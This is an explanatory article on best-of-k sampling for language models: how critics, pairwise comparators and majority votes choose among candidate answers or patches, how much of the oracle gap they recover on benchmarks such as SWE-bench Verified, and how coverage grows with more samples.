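# Best-of-k sampling with critics and pairwise comparators: how much of the oracle gap a selector recovers

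## Drawing many answers and submitting one

Best-of-k sampling is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model attempts the same problem k times, and a separate procedure, the selector, picks one attempt to submit. This can help because a model that fails a problem on one attempt will often solve it on another, but only if the selector can distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

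*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 software-repair tasks. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks. When the model made eight attempts at each task, at least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of them. A selector that chose one of the eight, without access to the tests that decide correctness, reached 76.4%. How close a selector can get to 79.0% depends on how well it can tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks just as plausible.

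### Why the answers differ

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The model then continues from there. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn 88% of the time at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the top token, and the answer hardly varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for drawing varied answers.

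One unusual token early on can change everything after it. In a maths solution, it may lead to a different method. The effect is larger when the model works as an agent, reading files and running commands, because a different token can lead it to open a different file, and what it finds there affects every later step.

### One bug, eight patches

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a bug from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed repair task. Calling the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" causes an error because the function reads the variable `kern` before it has a value. An agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, explores the code, and edits some files. Each run returns one patch, so eight independent runs produce eight patches.

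In this invented example, three of the eight patches move the faulty line so that it runs only after `kern` has a value. Two more catch the error and return nothing. One edits the wrong function, and one rewrites `kernS` from scratch. The last sets `kern` to an empty string at the start. This prevents the error, but Python treats the empty string as a substring of every string, so a later check is now true for every input. Whether this does any harm depends on the rest of the function, which the patch doesn't show.

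A selector now has to choose one patch to submit, and the hidden tests run only after that. OpenAI describes two kinds of hidden tests. The first kind fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed; here, the test checks that `kernS` turns the text into the right algebraic expression. The second kind passed before the change and must still pass, to show that the patch broke nothing else. If the submitted patch fails either kind, the task counts as failed, even if some of the other seven patches were good.

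The proposer is the model that writes the patches. Each complete patch is a candidate, and the eight candidates for one task form the pool. The selector is whatever picks from the pool, and the hidden grader is the test suite or answer key that decides correctness afterwards. Researchers often save a pool and run many selectors on it, so that differences in score come from how the selectors choose and not from luck in generating the candidates.

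Every problem has a solve rate, q: the probability that one sample from the proposer is correct. Pass@1 is the average of q over all the problems, or in other words the share of problems that a single sample solves. Oracle best-of-k is the share of problems whose pool of k holds at least one correct candidate. It is the score of an imaginary selector that peeks at the hidden grader, and no real selector can beat it on the same pool. A toy case with three problems and four samples each shows how the two come apart:

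| Problem | Correct answer | Four samples | Share correct | Correct candidate in pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18, 18, 26, 18 | 3/4 | yes |
| B | 7 | 9, 7, 9, 9 | 1/4 | yes |
| C | 40 | 44, 12, 44, 35 | 0 | no |

The shares in the fourth column are rough estimates of q, and their average, 1/3, estimates pass@1. Oracle best-of-4 is 2/3, since two of the three pools contain a correct answer. The difference, 1/3, is the oracle gap. A selector's recovery is the share of this gap that it gains. To gain all of it, a selector has to pick one of the three correct samples on A and the only correct one on B. No selector can succeed on C, because its pool has no correct answer.

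Coverage and pass@k are both names for oracle best-of-k. "Best-of-k" alone usually means a selection method that could be deployed. In *V-STaR* (2024), for example, it means choosing the candidate that a trained verifier ranks highest.

### Four ways to choose

A majority vote takes the most common answer in the pool, and needs no training or second model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models as self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning many times for each problem, then counted only the final answers. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems.

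A critic accepts, rejects or scores one candidate at a time. It can be a model trained for the job or a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. In the software-repair experiment, the critic gets the bug report and one patch, and returns a yes or no, a one-sentence reason and a confidence from 1 to 5.

A comparator takes two candidates and outputs which is better, or a tie. Because each output covers only one pair, selecting a single submission from a larger pool requires some kind of tournament. A pool of eight candidates contains 28 pairs.

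The fourth option is to run the candidate. Programming problems often come with a few example inputs and outputs, and a program that fails them is not worth submitting. The hidden grader usually checks far more than these visible tests, so a program can pass the examples and still be wrong.

### Where a vote works and where it can't

The toy table shows the main weakness of voting. Compared with a single sample, voting raises the chance of a correct answer on A from 3/4 to 1 but lowers it on B from 1/4 to 0. Over the three problems, voting scores 1/3, the same as no selection.

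*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that, as the number of samples grows, the probability that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer goes to one if the correct answer is the likelier of the two, and to zero if it is less likely. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. If a model is right only 30% of the time but its errors are spread over many different numbers, the correct answer will still win with enough samples. But if one mistake is the model's most common output, drawing more samples makes that mistake more certain to win.

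The gain from voting varies a good deal. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), who treat voting as a strong baseline in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that a vote over 32 samples took a 32-billion-parameter model from 51.9% to 66.6% on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used much smaller proposers and pools of eight, and voting fell further short of the oracle. On competition problems, it raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 48.8% to 58.6%, against an oracle of 75.0%. On school word problems, it raised an even smaller model from 49.1% to 66.9%, against an oracle of 83.6%. With a pool of only two, the vote on the word problems scored 49.6%, practically the same as a single sample, as expected, because two answers either agree or tie.

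All of this assumes that a program can tell when two answers are the same. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, point out that a vote needs a unique answer in closed form, such as a single number. Patches have no such answer. Two correct repairs of `kernS` can differ in a variable name or the line where they make the change, so eight patches may well be eight different strings with one vote each. Formal proofs are worse in a way, because every correct proof of a theorem ends in the statement given in the question, so only the text of the proof is left to compare.

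Voting can still be adapted to code. One way is to compare what programs do instead of how they look. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs every candidate on a set of test inputs, without being given the correct outputs, and picks the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others. For patches, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes systems that first reduce each patch to its syntax tree to remove formatting differences, and others that group patches by a numerical measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues put all the answers into one prompt and ask a model which is the most consistent with the rest. On school maths, where ordinary voting is also possible, this scored 90.2% with eight samples, compared with 90.4% for voting. It did worse with sixteen samples, perhaps because the model had trouble counting the answers.

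These methods still measure agreement rather than correctness. *EGSS* (2026), a paper on repair agents, uses the term "consensus errors" for cases where several runs settle on the same plausible but wrong fix. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried a consensus rule based on the similarity of the patches' text. A patch picked at random from their GPT-5.4 nano pools passed 68.4% of the time (the 67.0% above comes from a separate run), and the consensus rule got 70.0%, a gain of 1.6 points out of an available 10.6. A selector for patches therefore has to evaluate each candidate's content, which is what critics and comparators are used for.

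### Earlier selectors

Critics have been used to select answers since at least 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems, and trained a model to solve them. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times bigger. Accuracy rose as more solutions were drawn, up to about 400, and then fell. The team attributed the fall to the growing chance of including a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

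AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, chose among candidate programs by running them. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, drew up to a million programs for one problem and discarded those that failed the example tests, about 99% of them. Because thousands could remain, a second model generated new inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, largest groups first, up to ten in all, which is close to a vote on behaviour. With a million samples and up to ten submissions per problem, an easier standard than a single submission, filtering alone solved 31.8% of the validation problems and filtering plus grouping solved 34.2%.

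Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) described an earlier comparator, PairRanker, in *LLM-Blender*. They collected one answer from each of 11 models and trained a small network to read the instruction with two of the answers and predict which was better. They argued that good models produce answers of similar quality, and that a judge who scores each answer separately can miss a slight difference that a side-by-side comparison can reveal. Even people find it hard to judge quality without a direct comparison, they note. Their answers came from a mixture of models and their tasks were mostly open-ended instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how well a comparator can pick the one correct patch among several near-copies from a single weak model.

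### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in experiments on selection. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use all of them except GPQA, which Montgomery and colleagues include in their work on voting and verifiers.

| Benchmark | Task | What decides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects | hidden tests |
| LiveCodeBench | contest-style programming problems | hidden tests, with a few public ones |
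| MATH | 12,500 problems from high-school competitions; often only the hardest levels, 4 and 5 | final answer |
| GSM-Plus | school word problems in the manner of GSM8K | final answer |
| GPQA | difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry | answer key |
| miniF2F | mathematical statements to prove in a formal language | a proof checker such as Lean |

Faults in SWE-bench Verified can lower an oracle score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of those tests reject patches that work. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, no patch passed on 21% of the tasks, and some of those failures were probably caused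 by the benchmark rather than the proposer.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, evidently from training data. This memorization inflates pass@1. It affects comparisons between selectors on one fixed pool less, because all the selectors are evaluated on the same patches with the same tests, but a judge that has memorized the original fix still has an advantage.

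## Measuring how much of the gap is recovered

Recovery places a selector on a scale that runs from a single sample (0%) to the oracle (100%):

recovery = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (oracle best-of-k − pass@1)

In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, a single run solved 335 of the 500 tasks (67.0%), the selector 382 (76.4%) and the oracle 395 (79.0%). The selector therefore gained 47 tasks over a single run, compared with the oracle's 60, and recovered 78.3% of the gap.

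Recovery subtracts what the proposer achieves without selection. A simpler measure, the share of solvable tasks that the selector solves, omits this step and so overstates the selector's contribution. The selector solves 382 of the 395 solvable tasks, or 97%, but a patch picked at random would already solve about 87% of them, because most of the eight patches pass on most of these tasks.

### The headline experiment

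Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each task inside mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands in a code repository. They saved the patches and used the same model to judge them. The critic first voted five times on each patch, and a patch passed this lenient gate if even one vote was a yes. If no patch passed, the selector fell back on the critic's ranking.

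Next, the comparator judged every pair of surviving patches in both orders, because the order can affect its verdict. A patch won a pair only if it came out ahead both times. The selector then submitted the patch with the most wins. Without the gate, the comparator reached 75.8%, so the critics added only three tasks to the final score.

The selector submitted a passing patch on 382 tasks. On 13 others, it submitted a failing patch even though the pool contained a passing one. On the remaining 105, none of the eight patches passed. Generation therefore accounted for 89% of the 118 failures, and selection for 11%.

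*Agentic Systems as Boosting* (Galanti, 2026) concludes from this split that once a selector recovers most of the gap, more votes will help little, and further gains need a more diverse or more capable proposer. That seems right for this pool. But the count of 105 depends on the choice of k = 8, since some of those tasks would probably yield a correct patch on the ninth or twentieth attempt.

### Two figures for a single run

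The 67.0% in the formula comes from a run outside the pool. A better baseline is the average of the pool's eight runs, which is 68.4%. If those runs were slightly lucky, the oracle's and selector's scores would both be higher, but a baseline measured elsewhere would not. Subtracting the pool's own average removes this effect. An average of eight runs is also a steadier estimate than one run. With 68.4% in the formula, the selector gains 8.0 points out of 10.6, and recovery falls from 78% to about 75%.

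A difference of 1.4 points between runs of the same model is ordinary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, repeating each combination of model and software ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One agent built on Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with runs ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. According to the paper's power analysis, as cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain in pass@1 takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

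How much a shaky baseline matters depends on how close the selector is to the ceiling. The formula can also be written as

recovery = 1 − (oracle − selected) / (oracle − pass@1)

so the baseline appears only in the denominator, under the part of the gap that the selector missed. Here that part is 2.6 points, and a one-point error in the baseline moves recovery by about two points. For a selector that recovers only a quarter of a gap of the same size, the same error would move recovery by about six.

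The small number of misses is a larger source of uncertainty. The selector solves 13 fewer tasks than the oracle, and on another 500 tasks of the same kind that count would typically vary by three or four either way, which alone would move recovery by six or seven points. Whether to report 78% or 75% depends on which baseline is right, but a difference that small between two selectors can't be detected with this data unless both choose from the same patches.

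### The best row of a sweep

The headline selector requires a patch to receive a minimum number of yes votes out of five critic votes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried every minimum from one to five on the same 500 pools. Requiring one or two yes votes gave 76.4%, three or four gave 76.2%, and five gave 76.0%. The headline figure of 76.4% is therefore the best result among the settings they tried.

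The team may have chosen the lenient gate after seeing these scores. Their stated default for gated experiments is a yes-rate of 0.5, which requires at least three yes votes out of five, and that setting scored 76.2%. If the scores guided the choice, 76.4% is a slightly optimistic forecast for new tasks.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores also picks favourable noise, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The effect can be large. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in the random seed, then sampled 16 answers per problem from each copy on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time. Picking the copy that scored best on each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best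 single copy throughout. But when they shuffled the answers among the copies, which erases any real difference between them, the same procedure still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. When they used half of the answers to pick the copies and the other half to score them, the gap shrank to 2.0 points.

The oracle in that experiment picks a model, whose next answer may be worse than its record suggests. An oracle over saved patches picks a particular file that has already passed the tests, so the 79.0% isn't inflated in the same way. The critic threshold could inflate the measured recovery, but by five points at most, because the sweep from no gate to the best gate spans only three tasks, or 0.6 points.

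Sunkaraneni and colleagues also recomputed the selection repeatedly from the saved votes and averaged the scores. These averages are a better guide than any single row. With five critic votes per patch and five comparator votes per pair, as in the headline run, the average was 76.1%. It was 76.4% with three comparator votes, and 76.2% with three comparator votes and no critics. Measured from the pool average of 68.4%, recovery is 73% to 75%. About three quarters is therefore a fairer figure for this pool than 78%.

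### When the gap is small

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) reports an extreme case on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark. Hu used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate three pools of five answers for each question, or 594 pools. In 520 of them, all five answers were the same letter. The first answer was wrong and a later one right in only 18 pools, so the oracle gap was 3.0 percentage points.

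Hu then counted how many questions each selector fixed, by replacing a wrong first answer with a right one, and how many it harmed, by doing the reverse. A language model from the same family as the proposer fixed 5 of the 18 questions and harmed 15 of the 283 whose first answer was right, for a recovery of −56%. A smaller model from another family fixed 6 and harmed 20, for a recovery of −78%.

Accuracy fell by only 1.7 and 2.4 points, much less than those percentages suggest. Similarly, a gain of 1.7 points could have counted as 56% recovery. The counts of fixes and harms explain the result better than the ratio does. The first selector changed only 5% of right answers to wrong ones, but there were 283 right answers and only 18 wrong ones it could fix, so it would have needed to fix 15 of the 18 to break even.

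On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, Hu found an oracle gap of four to six problems, so solving one more problem raises recovery by 17 to 25 percentage points. In the GPT-5.4 nano pools, solving one more task raises it by about two points.

### Other proposers and other tasks

Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more proposers on SWE-bench Verified: two Qwen models and Google's Gemma-31B. For this comparison, they used the same selector on all four pools, which used only comparators, with three votes per pair. They also tested selection on mathematics, contest programming and formal proof.

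| Task and proposer | Problems | k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 500 | 8 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen-27B | 500 | 8 | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen-A3B | 500 | 8 | 58% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-31B | 500 | 8 | 27% |
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 | 500 | 8 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus | 1,319 | 8 | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench | 258 | 5 | 46% |
| miniF2F, hard problems | 164 | 5 | 43% |

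The first row covers the same patches as the headline experiment, but its figure is lower than 78% because the baseline is the pool average and the common selector scored 75.7%.

The most informative comparison is between GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-27B. Their pools have almost the same oracle score (79.0% and 79.2%) and similar pass@1 (68.4% and 66.4%). The selector followed the same procedure on both, but it recovered 69% of the gap for GPT-5.4 nano and 46% for Qwen-27B. Neither score would have predicted this difference. It must come from the patches themselves, probably from how closely Qwen-27B's wrong patches resemble its right ones.

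Recovering a larger share of the gap doesn't always mean a larger gain. The selector recovered a smaller share with Qwen-A3B than with GPT-5.4 nano, but Qwen-A3B's gap was more than twice as wide, at 22.8 points against 10.6. Selection therefore added 13.3 points to Qwen-A3B and 7.3 to GPT-5.4 nano. Someone deciding whether to deploy a selector would care more about the gain in points than the share recovered.

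Most of the remaining failures on each of these pools are still failures of generation, but in some the selector missed a correct patch. With the common selector, this happened in 14% of the failures on the GPT-5.4 nano pool, 25% on Qwen-27B, 29% on Qwen-A3B and 35% on Gemma-31B. A perfect selector would solve about 69 more tasks on the Gemma pool.

The lower half of the table needs more caution, because the proposer and the judge change along with the task. On the two mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters recovered more of the gap than any judge did on software. This may be because a small model can work through a school problem while judging it, whereas a judge that reads only a bug report and a patch has to guess how the rest of the code behaves.

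The result for miniF2F has the weakest statistical support, with a p-value of 0.064. If selection had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. With 164 problems, the experiment may have been too small.

The team also varied the number of candidates on GSM-Plus. Recovery was 77% with two candidates, 80% with four and 77% with eight, while selected accuracy rose from 60.2% to 69.7% and then to 75.5%. Recovery hardly changed because oracle accuracy rose along with selected accuracy, so flat recovery doesn't mean that extra samples have stopped helping.

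### Against free controls

Judging requires model calls, so a judge should beat selection rules that need none. Where answers can be counted, the obvious rule is the majority vote. On MATH, the vote described earlier recovers 37% of the gap, while the judges recover 85%. On GSM-Plus, the vote recovers 52% and the judges recover 77%.

Hu got the opposite result on difficult MATH problems, with a stronger proposer and five candidates per problem. A language model that chose among the candidates scored 3.2 points below majority vote, correcting 17 of the vote's errors but replacing 41 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Hu's selector did not run a tournament of pairs and a stronger proposer makes the vote harder to beat. Hu also improved the vote itself by 4.7 points, without extra model calls, by using a program to count mathematically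 equivalent answers as the same answer. A judge's margin over majority vote therefore depends partly on how carefully the vote is implemented.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried several free rules for selecting patches on the four SWE-bench pools, including the similarity consensus described earlier and choosing the shortest patch.

| Pool | Random patch | First patch | Shortest patch | Consensus | Comparators | Oracle |
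|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-27B | 66.4% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-A3B | 53.8% | 54.8% | 29.4% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-31B | 56.0% | 61.8% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% |

On the first three pools, the comparators recover far more of the gap than the best free rule, which recovers only 15% to 17%. Choosing the shortest patch generally works poorly. On the Qwen-A3B pool, this rule scored 29.4%, far below a random pick, perhaps because that model's failed runs tend to produce very short patches.

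On the Gemma pool, the comparators score 61.0%, below both consensus (62.6%) and choosing the shortest patch (62.8%). They also score below the first patch (61.8%), so running Gemma-31B once and submitting the result would have done slightly better than running it eight times and choosing a patch by tournament.

Gemma's first run scored 6.6 points higher than the average of its other seven. If the eight runs were interchangeable, the first should score about the same as the rest, as it does for GPT-5.4 nano. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because 6.6 points is more than the difference between the best and worst of ten runs in any configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Something about the later runs was probably different.

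The transfer table's 27% recovery on the Gemma pool uses the average of all eight runs as its baseline. With the first run as the baseline, recovery is −6%. The comparators did improve on a random patch by 5.0 points, but if seven of the eight runs were unusually poor, part of that gain may have come from avoiding damaged candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat Gemma as a boundary case for their method, but the result may also reflect how the pool was generated.

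Some tasks have an even better free control. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program can check whether a plan works. A Qwen model generated five plans for each of 598 puzzles, and the first plan was valid 59.5% of the time. Selecting with either the judges or the checker raised this to 99.0%. A reliable checker finds a valid plan whenever the pool contains one, so 99.0% is also the oracle score, and the judges recovered the entire gap. However, the judges used several times as many tokens, so a user with access to the checker would have no reason to use them.

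The same team also tested selection on CommonGen, where the model has to write a sentence that includes a set of required concepts. The first sentence the model generated met the requirement 80.5% of the time. Selection by critics alone left this almost unchanged at 80.7%, but adding comparators lowered it to 73.0%. The comparators' choices did not match the grader's test of whether every required concept appears.

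## How the ceiling rises with more samples, and where it stops

Drawing more samples raises the oracle score. How fast it rises depends on how much the solve rates differ from problem to problem.

On a problem with solve rate q, one sample fails with probability 1 − q. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the pool contains a correct candidate with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Averaging over the problems gives the oracle score:

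oracle best-of-k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − q)^k

Averaging the solve rates before applying the formula gives too high a result. Suppose three problems have solve rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0. With eight samples each, the proposer almost certainly solves the first, solves the second 94% of the time and never solves the third, so the oracle scores about 65%. Applying the formula to the average solve rate of 0.4 would give 98%. The table shows the same comparison for the GSM-Plus pools of Sunkaraneni and colleagues.

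| Samples | Three problems: oracle | Three problems: from average rate | GSM-Plus: oracle | GSM-Plus: from average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 58.7% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 64.7% | 98.3% | 83.6% | 99.5% |

The error arises because many of the correct answers are to problems the proposer has already solved, so they add nothing to the oracle score. At two samples, the error exactly equals the variance of the solve rates across problems. On GSM-Plus it is 10.5 points, a standard deviation of about 0.32, so solve rates near 80% and near 17% are both unremarkable.

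*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, averages a 27% solve rate per attempt on MATH problems. If every problem had that solve rate, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the test.

The formula also gives the value of one more sample. Sample k + 1 helps only if it succeeds where the first k all failed, so it raises the oracle score by the average of q(1 − q)^k over all problems. Easy problems soon stop contributing because an earlier sample has already solved them, and very hard problems never contribute much because q is small. In the three-problem example, the ninth sample adds 0.6 points, and all later samples together add another 1.3.

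### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known measurement of this curve comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). *Large Language Monkeys* drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from open models on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and coverage kept rising over the whole range. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repair tasks that each need changes to only one file, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt, but the 56% is an oracle score.

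For mathematics, the team also tried to select an answer without the answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, working from the same samples, puts the majority vote near 43%, which recovers about 23% of the gap between pass@1 (27%) and the oracle (98%). A vote can't use the extra coverage because the new correct answers are far too rare to win it.

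Some of these rare successes may not be real solutions. Grading checks only the final answer, and a model can guess a small whole number by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. Of the 15 from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong. This is some reassurance for solve rates of a few percent, but luck is a more plausible explanation for a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples.

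### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that coverage on most of their tasks roughly follows the curve exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative constants. Once coverage is high, the share of problems left unsolved is close to a power law in k, so each doubling of k removes nearly the same fraction of those that remain.

A power law in the average failure rate is puzzling at first, because the chance of k straight failures on any single problem, (1 − q)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the MATH samples from the Pythia models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over problems followed a power law.

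This happens because problems differ in solve rate. If solve rates q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − q)^k is 1/(k + 1), so nine samples leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 samples leave 1%. If every problem had a solve rate of 0.5, nine samples would leave only 0.2%. After k samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with solve rates below about 1/k. The chance that any one of them stays unsolved falls exponentially with k, but by the time that chance is small, most of the remaining problems have even lower solve rates.

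Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of solve rates q behaves like q^(b−1) near zero, for some positive b, the share of problems left unsolved after k samples falls like k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in coverage implies a heavy tail of nearly unsolvable problems. A smaller b means a heavier tail and slower progress. Halving the failures takes four times as many samples at b = 0.5 and sixteen times at b = 0.25.

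Small pools contain little information about this tail. With 100 samples per problem, problems with solve rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 will both usually show zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the solve rates and group together all rates too small to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the coverage curve. The advantage may not carry over to forecasts on real data. When Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict coverage at up to 8,192 samples, a plain power law was off by 2.6 points on average and a fitted distribution of solve rates was off by 3.3.

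The fitted curve approaches 100% as k grows, so it doesn't allow for problems that stay unsolved no matter how many samples are drawn.

### Blind spots and bad luck

A blind spot is a problem with q = 0. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use this definition to split the oracle's misses into two parts:

share missed with k samples = share of problems with q = 0 + contribution of (1 − q)^k from problems with q > 0

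The first part, the share of blind spots, is the same for every k. The second part, bad luck, is the share of problems that the proposer can solve but did not solve in k attempts. Bad luck vanishes as k grows, according to their lemma, so the oracle score approaches 1 minus the share of blind spots.

For a benchmark with finitely many problems, the bad-luck part goes to zero as k grows because it can't exceed (1 − q)^k for the problem with the lowest positive solve rate q. With infinitely many problems, there may be no lowest positive rate. However, lowering a cutoff makes the problems with positive rates below it as small a share as desired, and for all the other problems with q > 0, the chance of k failures still goes to zero. In the example with rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, eight samples miss about 35% of the problems, with 33.3 points from the blind spot and 1.9 points from bad luck.

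In practice, it is hard to tell a blind spot from a problem that the proposer sometimes solves. A proposer with a solve rate of 0.3 on a problem will fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Most of the 44 MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved would have looked like blind spots after ten attempts. After 10,000 attempts, coverage was 98.4%, so only two of the 128 problems remained unsolved. At least 42 of the 44 were therefore not blind spots, if the rare correct answers count as real solutions.

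It makes sense to count a problem as a blind spot when the model's solve rate is far below 1/k for any affordable k, even if the rate isn't zero. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability unless the software discards unlikely ones, so every possible patch does too. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. But for someone paying for samples, a solve rate of one in a billion is as bad as zero. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests programming problem in 10,000 attempts per problem.

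By this looser standard, GPT-5.4 nano seems to have many blind spots on SWE-bench Verified. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues doubled the number of attempts from eight to sixteen, the oracle score rose by only one task, from 79.0% to 79.2%. If each of the 105 tasks unsolved after eight attempts had even a 2% chance of being solved on each attempt, eight more attempts should have solved about 16 of them. A power law fitted to the scores at one and eight attempts (68.4% and 79.0%) predicts almost 82% at sixteen. A fit to two points is crude, but the curve seems to flatten faster than a power law would.

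As the team points out, the plateau still gives only an upper limit on the number of tasks the model cannot solve. If all 104 remaining tasks had a solve rate of 1 in 1,000, eight more attempts at each would be expected to solve fewer than one of them, and the curve would look just as flat. Sixteen attempts are enough to conclude that another sixteen would solve too few new tasks to justify the compute, but not that the remaining tasks are impossible for this model.

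### Adding a second proposer

A second model might solve some problems that the first can't. When the pool contains samples from both models, the oracle fails on a problem only if every sample is wrong. As the number of samples from each model grows, the only problems left unsolved are those that neither model can solve.

Splitting samples between two models raises coverage more when the models can solve different problems. For example, two models might each have a 0.5 chance per sample of solving any problem in one half of a set, and no chance on the other half. Eight samples from either model cover about 50% of the problems. Four samples from each still cover about 50% if both models can solve the same half, but 94% if they can solve opposite halves. If the two halves are unrelated, so that a quarter of the problems are beyond both models, coverage is 72%.

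Real models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and that on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Other pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests had estimated correlations between 0.67 and 0.96.

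Whether a second model will help depends on how well it does on the problems the first model still fails after k attempts, so its average score is a poor guide. Iyengar's exact condition weights each problem by (1 − q)^k, where q is the first model's solve rate on that problem, and compares the two models on the weighted problems. As k grows, the weight shifts to the problems that are hardest for the first model. A model that is worse overall can therefore still help if it sometimes solves problems that the first model almost never solves.

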